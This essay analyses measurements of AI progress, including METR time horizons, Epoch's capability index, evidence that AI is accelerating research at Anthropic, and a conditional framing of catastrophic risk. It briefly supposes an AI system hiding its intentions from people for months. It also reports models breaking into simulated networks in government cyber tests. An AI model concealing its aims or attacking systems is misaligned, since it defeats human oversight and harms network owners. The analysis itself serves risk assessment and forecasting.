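The long-run doubling time of seven months comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR later expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228. The long-run figure stayed the same, but the estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Some of that difference came from the change in tasks, not from AI progress. When METR used the new task set on the same models, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Lower estimates for old models and higher estimates for new ones make the trend line steeper.

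On 20 November 2026, METR updated the chart again. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The update also included open-ended tasks that depend on judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

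One likely reason is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many things and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the result. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

But models are getting better at this kind of work too. A year ago, METR rated the best ones "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The results show that judgement lags behind coding, but they can't show whether the lag is six months or ten years.

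### Why the longest tasks give the least certain estimates

A week-long task takes a week of a skilled person's time to measure, so METR has few good measurements at that length. Of the 228 tasks in its earlier set, only 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

The curve also becomes hard to fit once a model passes nearly every task. METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time to locate the 50% point. If there are hardly any, the point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky runs can change the estimate greatly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings.

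The human completion times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating them as exact. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that most people failed can look shorter than it is. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all models equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

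ErnestScribbler couldn't test one exception. If METR's best people worked on the hardest tasks, they would have finished faster than a typical expert. METR would then have underestimated the length of the longest tasks, and the true trend would be steeper.

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, a doubling of the time horizon might not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have been easy because it fell within this range.

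Time horizons also differ with the set of tasks used. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate, and GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, four times METR's revised estimate. On these tasks, the horizon doubles about every five months. So the claim that "AI has a time horizon of a week" means little unless the reader knows which tasks were used.

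### Epoch AI's index and its test for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need human times. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are at the same time. In its standard form, the expected score is

**1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))**

where θ is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one that is two units better scores 88%, and one that is four units better scores 98%. The last two units of ability add only ten points, which is why a single test stops being useful once models do well on it.

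Overlapping tests make it possible to compare models that never took the same test. If GPT-4 and a later model both took an easy test, and that model and GPT-5 both took a hard one, the later model's results link GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

These scores are good for ranking models, but the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. A five-point gain on the ECI might make a model slightly better at exams, or it might let the model finish a research project alone.

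Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. This is a better test than seeing which curve best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

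Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The two lines imply that progress sped up once, around 2024, rather than continuing to speed up. But several curves that keep bending upwards predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

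The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't been training them to work that way. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could easily have missed a change. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

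### What OpenAI and Google see in use

AI companies can also measure how well agents do real work for their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) reported that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks of two to four hours without help, far below what a horizon of a working week would suggest. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did worse on work from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

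Results depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Agents also needed supervision on longer jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

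Ramez Naam thinks such figures undermine forecasts of imminent superintelligence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons based on benchmarks with horizons based on work inside OpenAI and Google, all at 80% success. For models that METR hasn't tested, he estimates the benchmark horizon from the ECI, using the past relationship between the two measures.

| Benchmark horizon or forecast at 80% success | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
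|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the ECI for the same models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Estimated from the ECI for the best models on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The estimated horizon for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours. Dividing this by 133 gives an internal horizon of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about nine minutes at Google.

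Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Naam thinks benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark over the messier ones that make up real work. He also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

One of the three objections he discusses in an addendum is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. Converting one score into another adds error, but a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, far more than the errors ErnestScribbler found in METR's horizons. The comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't use the ECI, and its gap is even larger.

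Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares the best models anywhere with what OpenAI sees in its own offices. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, which compares like with like, but Anthropic's agents could still do much better on real work. Naam says he used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so.

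The objection about impossible tasks is a bigger problem for his figures. Every task in METR's set has a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there or to make a hopeless idea work. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 80%, so it has no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is affected much less, since with 15% impossible tasks an agent needs to succeed at only 59% of the rest.

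OpenAI's own figures suggest that something like this is happening. Its agents succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 46% of the time on tasks of around three hours, whereas METR's formula with s equal to 1 gives about 21% at three hours. The agents must therefore be failing at many short tasks for reasons other than length, such as vague instructions, missing background or impossible requests, so a 12-minute horizon makes them look much weaker than they are.

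But Naam's main point still holds. An agent that can finish a week-long benchmark task can't yet take over a week of an employee's work, and anyone who equates the two will expect too much of agents too soon.

The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would delay real-world results by about 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and by about three years if it doubles every seven. If the gap keeps growing, the benchmark trend is a much weaker guide to when AI will take over research. Naam's evidence that the gap is growing covers only four months, and changes in the work may have distorted it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) noted that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If staff hand over harder work whenever the models improve, success rates will rise more slowly than the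 models' ability.

### The gap between best and dependable performance

A model can also fail at things that almost anyone can do. Researchers at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) from 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, and tested 18 models on it. Given several tries, the models could solve nearly all the questions, but they were often inconsistent when given the same question again or a slightly altered version.

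The inconsistency was worst in basic visual perception, where giving models more reasoning time helped little. The test covers only elementary questions, so it doesn't measure how often AI makes mistakes in general. Weak visual perception may also matter little for a system that works mainly with code.

The exam shows why a score for one attempt can be misleading. If an agent gets each step of a job right 97% of the time and can't notice its mistakes, it will finish 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time. An agent that checks its work can do much better. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% success, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. So its chart can't show whether AI is dependable enough for work where one failure in a hundred is too many.

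### Which measure matters for existential risk

Average dependability matters most for how quickly AI replaces people in ordinary jobs. An accountant whose work is right only half the time is useless, even if that half is excellent. Dependability would also matter for an AI system that had to hide its intentions for months, because each mistake could give it away.

Peak ability matters more where failures do little harm and success is easy to recognise. If an agent has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 50 attempts give it a better than 99% chance of proving it at least once, and a proof checker can reject the failures. Similarly, in parts of AI research, a company can run thousands of small experiments and keep the few that improve its models. Low success rates on delegated tasks are therefore weaker evidence against rapid self-improvement than they first seem,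 though they matter more for large training runs, which cost too much to repeat.

Some dangers depend on one skill. An AI that could break into almost any computer network would be dangerous even if it designed poor experiments and misread simple pictures. An average over many abilities would give little warning of such a skill, so governments also test for dangerous skills directly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported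 that the two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This doesn't prove near-perfect dependability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20, but it does rule out luck as the explanation. The same models that can't be trusted with many routine research tasks are consistently good at this task.

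AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so the results don't show what the models would do for ordinary users. The test also measured only what the models could do when told to attack, so it doesn't show whether they would ever choose to.

Even so, they went from never succeeding to always succeeding within a few model releases. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI. A pass-or-fail test gives little warning, because a model that is close to succeeding gets the same result as one that is far from it. It also stops being informative once models pass it, so Zero Energy can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra can only just break in or could handle a network ten times harder.

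### What data would settle the dispute

OpenAI or Google could settle much of the argument with Naam by taking a random sample of the tasks their staff give to agents and having skilled people attempt them too. That would show how long the tasks take and which ones are impossible. The companies could then run the same models on METR's tasks and measure their horizons directly instead of estimating them from the ECI. Publishing the success rate at every task length, instead of a single horizon, would show whether agents fail because tasks are long or for some other reason.

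The companies would also have to keep the sample fixed and repeat the test with each new model. If the success rate rose as fast on real tasks as on METR's tasks, the gap would only mean that progress on real tasks is delayed. If it rose much more slowly on real tasks, Naam would be right that the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI could take over research. Figures from Anthropic would matter most, because METR's estimate of acceleration, the most alarming one, comes from there.

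AISI could repeat its tests of dangerous skills with the safeguards on, since that is how the public uses the models. It could also record how far each model gets, because partial progress would give some warning before the first success. It already plans to test models from other companies.

Judgement will be the hardest to measure. Reviewers could compare research proposals from people and AI without knowing which were which, but they might prefer ideas that sound plausible. A better test would be to carry out the proposals and see which worked. If that took a year, the horizon would have doubled more than three times at the current rate, and the results would describe models that companies had already replaced.

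## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Anyone who extends a growth curve assumes that whatever drove past growth will keep working the same way, which may not hold for AI. If better AI makes researchers faster, and faster researchers make better AI, future growth will be faster than past growth. But if the recent acceleration had a cause that can't recur, such as a company catching up on neglected research, future growth will be slower than the latest rate.

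Suppose a company made two years' worth of progress in the past year, measured at its old rate. Over the next three years, it will make three years' worth if it returns to the old rate, six if it keeps up the new pace, and 28 if its pace doubles every year. The past year looks the same in all three cases, so a forecaster needs to know why progress sped up. Some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

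### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its own models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

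METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also notes that Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

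Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after, though this could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models alone. There could still have been both a jump and a faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one, also fits well. Progress would still have accelerated, but by less than METR's headline figure.

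METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably helped start the speed-up in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of it. People still do much of the work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

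The 80% figure is hard to check because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The company also removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The full evidence might not settle the question either, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

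METR's staff don't seem to have been looking for this result, which makes it somewhat more credible. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, Cotra explains, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be automation rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

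Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from mid-July's models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

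In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because the policy counts expected progress, Anthropic can meet the threshold before its research is going twice as fast, so the announcement only weakly confirms METR's finding. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic's research is already going twice as fast.

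### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. She estimated, under several assumptions, that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as fast to double the company's progress.

Cotra treats progress as growth in effective compute, which depends on both training computation and algorithms. She assumes that training computation keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If the two used to contribute equally, each supplied one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four then requires three units from algorithms, so algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If training computation used to contribute half as much as algorithms, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, including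 about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from the computing power they use to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

**algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)**

She also assumes that experimental computing power has stayed on its old trend. Because of the square root, doubling algorithmic progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

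Cotra's last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so each new improvement takes more work. Anthropic is still hiring people at roughly the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the labour uplift must be about 10, though she says it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

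In Cotra's picture, an uplift of ten gives each researcher ten days to work for every calendar day. This speeds up research more than turning each researcher into a team of ten would, because ten people get in each other's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

Errors grow at each step. The table applies her method to different speed-ups. It assumes that algorithms and training computation contributed equally in the past, and it leaves out the allowance for harder ideas.

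| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not be surprised by any of these speed-ups, yet the highest uplift is almost ten times the lowest. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration and works out how large the uplift must then be, so it can't show that AI was the cause. An implausible answer would be a reason to doubt the assumptions.

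Thomas Kwa, also of METR, tried to use the amount of code Anthropic produces to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree with the result. The amount of code can be a poor guide to progress. If coding takes half of a project's time and the rest of the work can't go any faster, even instant coding only doubles the number of projects a team can finish. The team might also write ten times as much code to test more ideas and still find only a few more good ones. In September, OpenAI said coding agents were "meaningfully accelerating" its staff's research, but that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with measures such as the amount of code or the number of experiments.

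### The missing computing power

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and showed how a sevenfold labour uplift could explain most of the acceleration. He later changed his mind, partly because METR had ruled out faster growth only in training computation, not in the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely. Researchers who have ideas faster need more computing power to test them, so a company whose staff had become much more productive would be foolish not to provide it. He uses a model by Greenblatt that is close to Cotra's:

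**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45**

If Anthropic's experimental computing power had risen to twice its trend level, the model would predict overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help. Computing power has an even larger effect on the required uplift. To triple software progress through labour alone, researchers would have to work about 7.4 times as fast, but they would only have to work three times as fast if experimental computing power also tripled. Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that accounting for experimental computing power would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to under half.

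But Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, not from figures, and a company can't always get more chips when it wants them. Agents also use computing power. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. The chips running those agents weren't available for experiments.

Even if Tadepalli is right, AI may still have been the indirect cause, since its help made the extra experiments worthwhile. The distinction between AI's help and extra computing power matters more for the future, because AI can make researchers faster without new chips, but a company can't keep giving them a larger share of its computing power once they have most of it.

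### Would Anthropic fire 98% of its researchers?

Tadepalli also finds a sevenfold uplift hard to believe. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing either 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experimental computing power to losing its best models.

The figure for computing power follows from Greenblatt's model, in which a sevenfold gain in labour has the same effect as an almost 11-fold gain in computing power. The figure for staff fits a rule in which a team's output grows with the square root of its size. On that rule, making everyone seven times as fast raises output as much as having 49 times as many people, so a company could keep only one researcher in 49 and still produce as much as before.

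Cotra's picture implies similar trade-offs, absurd as they sound. If no number of new hires could match AI's help, then that help must be worth a great many people. This implication shows how extreme her estimate is but doesn't refute it.

OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. Under the assumptions that equated a sevenfold uplift with a 98% staff cut, both answers imply a roughly 1.3-fold uplift, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster.

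That is far below 12, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI compared its newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so 1.3 is the gain since that model, not the gain over working without AI. The researchers also work at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than 1.3.

Anthropic's 12-fold figure is weak evidence too. It comes from polls on Slack, an office messaging service, in which staff used emoji to show how much faster the latest model made them. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple encouraged high answers, and doubts that they would have called themselves 1,100% more productive if asked for a percentage. With AI, he wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of the usual week, a fivefold speed-up, but he doesn't think AI speeds up all his work that much.

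METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and it was just as critical of a survey that pointed the other way. Anthropic's February risk report used a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk from automating research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the wording and the limited choice of answers, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered the survey weak evidence for it.

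### Google and an earlier speed-up at OpenAI

Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind's newest models compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, although its best public model was far behind theirs six months earlier. If AI's help decided who made the fastest progress, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled away from the rest.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and investment in how it organised its work.

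But a few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal while only keeping progress at its old rate. Things may also have changed since the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant a milder kind of self-improvement than people who fear an intelligence explosion do. His remark weakens the case that Google caught up without much help from AI, but it doesn't show that Google's progress has accelerated.

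The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), based on a comparison of different companies' public ECI scores. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's speed-up may also have come from training models to reason, rather than from coding agents.

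This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Progress across the leading models had already sped up once, and Anthropic's increase did not double that pace again. This doesn't rule out METR's explanation, since METR also thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR claims that AI is now the main reason progress has stayed fast, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence for that.

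### OpenAI's falling loss

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well it does this by its loss:

**loss = −average of log(p)**

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on part of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

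*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown.

Either AI-assisted research or a backlog of ordinary research could have caused this. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used the computing power it had built up in the meantime.

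The timing fits this explanation, and gw is right that anyone who sees self-improvement in the graph should rule it out first. It is harder to judge whether it accounts for the size of the fall. At the old rate, the loss would take more than five years to fall as far as it does in nine months at the new rate. That seems too much for a two-year backlog, but if OpenAI had been stuck for two years, the old rate would understate its usual pace.

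Loss also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Kaplan makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also published Anthropic's own loss curve. OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend, but its ECI scores haven't. METR's hypothesis is that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

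The sudden change at OpenAI is in loss, while the one METR found at Anthropic is in benchmark scores. Both could come from AI-assisted research, but neither directly confirms the other.

### Automated research and an intelligence explosion

If AI explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, companies are closer to fully automating AI research than most people thought. But an intelligence explosion might not follow, because research could speed up by a large factor and then stay at the new pace.

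Suppose computing power is fixed, and each improvement in AI helps researchers make another the following month. If each improvement is 80% as large as the one before, the gains are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and they never add up to more than five. If each is 120% as large, the gains are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, and progress keeps accelerating, though the two cases look much alike early on.

Davidson breaks the feedback into three stages. A higher ECI score gives a company more research labour. More labour increases its total research effort, which also depends on computing power. More effort then raises the ECI score again.

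METR's report made him think the first stage was much stronger than he had believed. Research labour seems to have grown a great deal while AECI rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He would have expected that much growth in labour to require a much larger rise in ability.

He changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster. But a shortage of chips could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and Anthropic is far below that cap. Some new algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, in which case researchers couldn't discover them faster than the company could build the data centres. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident,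 and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones.

Davidson thinks the third stage is a bit stronger than he had believed, since some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration have more reason to accept this. If researchers got little extra help from AI and progress still doubled in speed, each unit of effort must have achieved more, unless Anthropic also hired faster or gave its researchers far more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic probably did give them far more computing power.

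Davidson concludes that the evidence for accelerating progress "could still go either way". He also expects fully automated research to make progress much faster even if the feedback is too weak to keep it accelerating, which could leave people little time to respond.

### From AI research to everything else

Even a very strong feedback loop might mainly improve one skill, AI research. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is not necessarily a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which Lifland and colleagues expect could automate all white-collar work. Their model treats going from SAR to TED-AI as a further milestone in AI research, so in their model faster research also brings TED-AI closer. Their high estimate of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on this assumption.

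Tadepalli points out that people who expect slower progress usually dispute this step. They think the limit will be something AI research can't supply, such as data from other fields. An AI improving its own training can run thousands of experiments and compare the results. Treaty negotiation is harder to learn, however fast the AI works, because negotiations can't be rerun, there are few past examples, much of what mattered in them is secret, and it may take years to see whether a treaty worked.

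One reply is that people become experts from far less data than today's models need, so it must be possible to learn that way. An SAR might discover how, as Kokotajlo expects. That makes the step plausible but doesn't show that it would take months instead of years. Human diplomats also learn by working with people over a long career, and an AI might need some of that experience too.

METR's assessment didn't cover this step, so someone could accept all of its findings and still expect TED-AI in the 2030s. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck in less clearly defined work plausible, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

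A slow step would lower the stakes, but an SAR that was a poor diplomat could still be dangerous inside an AI company.

### What would settle the matter

The quickest way to test Tadepalli's main objection would be for Anthropic to publish how much computing power its researchers have used for experiments each quarter since early 2024. If that amount stayed on trend, AI probably accounts for a large share of the acceleration. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it divides its computing power and how much research AI does, and it plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. If another group saw the same evidence as METR and independently arrived at about 80%, readers would have less need to rely on one team's judgement.

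Anthropic could also ask its researchers OpenAI's question about computing power and staff, but compare today's best models with having no AI at all. METR recommends larger samples, different wording and more precise answer choices. An experiment would be better still. A company could give its newest model to some randomly chosen projects and a year-old model to others, then have reviewers judge the results without knowing which model each project used. That would measure the uplift directly, though few companies would want to slow down part of their research while competing with others.

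Some of the explanations also lead to different predictions. If Anthropic was just late to benefit from reasoning models, its scores should keep rising in a straight line at about the new rate. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should soon start to fall more slowly. If feedback is strong, progress should speed up again, and at more than one company. A few more model releases could help tell these explanations apart, unless the companies agree to slow down first.

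None of this would show how quickly an SAR could lead to TED-AI. To find out, researchers would have to track whether models improve as fast at tasks such as negotiation, management and legal strategy as at AI research. If those skills keep falling further behind while research speeds up, the sceptics' bottleneck is probably real.

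## How capability could turn into catastrophe

Even if forecasters agreed on when AI would cross a dangerous threshold, they could still disagree widely about the risk, because each would multiply the chance of crossing it by their own estimate of how likely catastrophe would be afterward.

Two people might both think AI has a 40% chance of reaching the threshold by 2030, and both raise that to 80% after reading METR's findings on Anthropic. But one might put the risk of existential catastrophe if AI reaches the threshold at 1%, and the other at 30%.

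| Chance of reaching the threshold by 2030 | Risk by 2030 if the conditional risk is 1% | Risk by 2030 if the conditional risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4% | 12% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 24% |

Both people's estimates of the risk double, but one rises by less than half a percentage point and the other by 12 points. More news about growth couldn't make them agree. Even if the less worried person became certain that AI would reach the threshold by 2030, their estimate would be only 1%, a twelfth of the other person's estimate before reading anything.

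### When speed changes the conditional risk

The table keeps the conditional risk the same when AI's arrival date changes, which is probably wrong. If AI arrives sooner, people will have less time to learn how to control it. Suppose this raises the more worried person's conditional risk from 30% to 45%. The risk by 2030 then triples from 12% to 36%, instead of doubling. But better AI can also help with defence, for example by finding security flaws for engineers to fix. If that halved the conditional risk from 30% to 15%, the risk by 2030 would stay at 12%.

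Which effect is larger depends on how much AI speeds up safety work compared with everything else. Suppose the threshold is four years away, and AI then doubles the pace of progress, so that it is two years away. If safety research also goes twice as fast, the same amount will be done before the threshold arrives. If it stays at its old pace, only half as much will be done. Some safety work is hard to speed up, because legislatures need time to pass laws and people need time to gain experience using a model.

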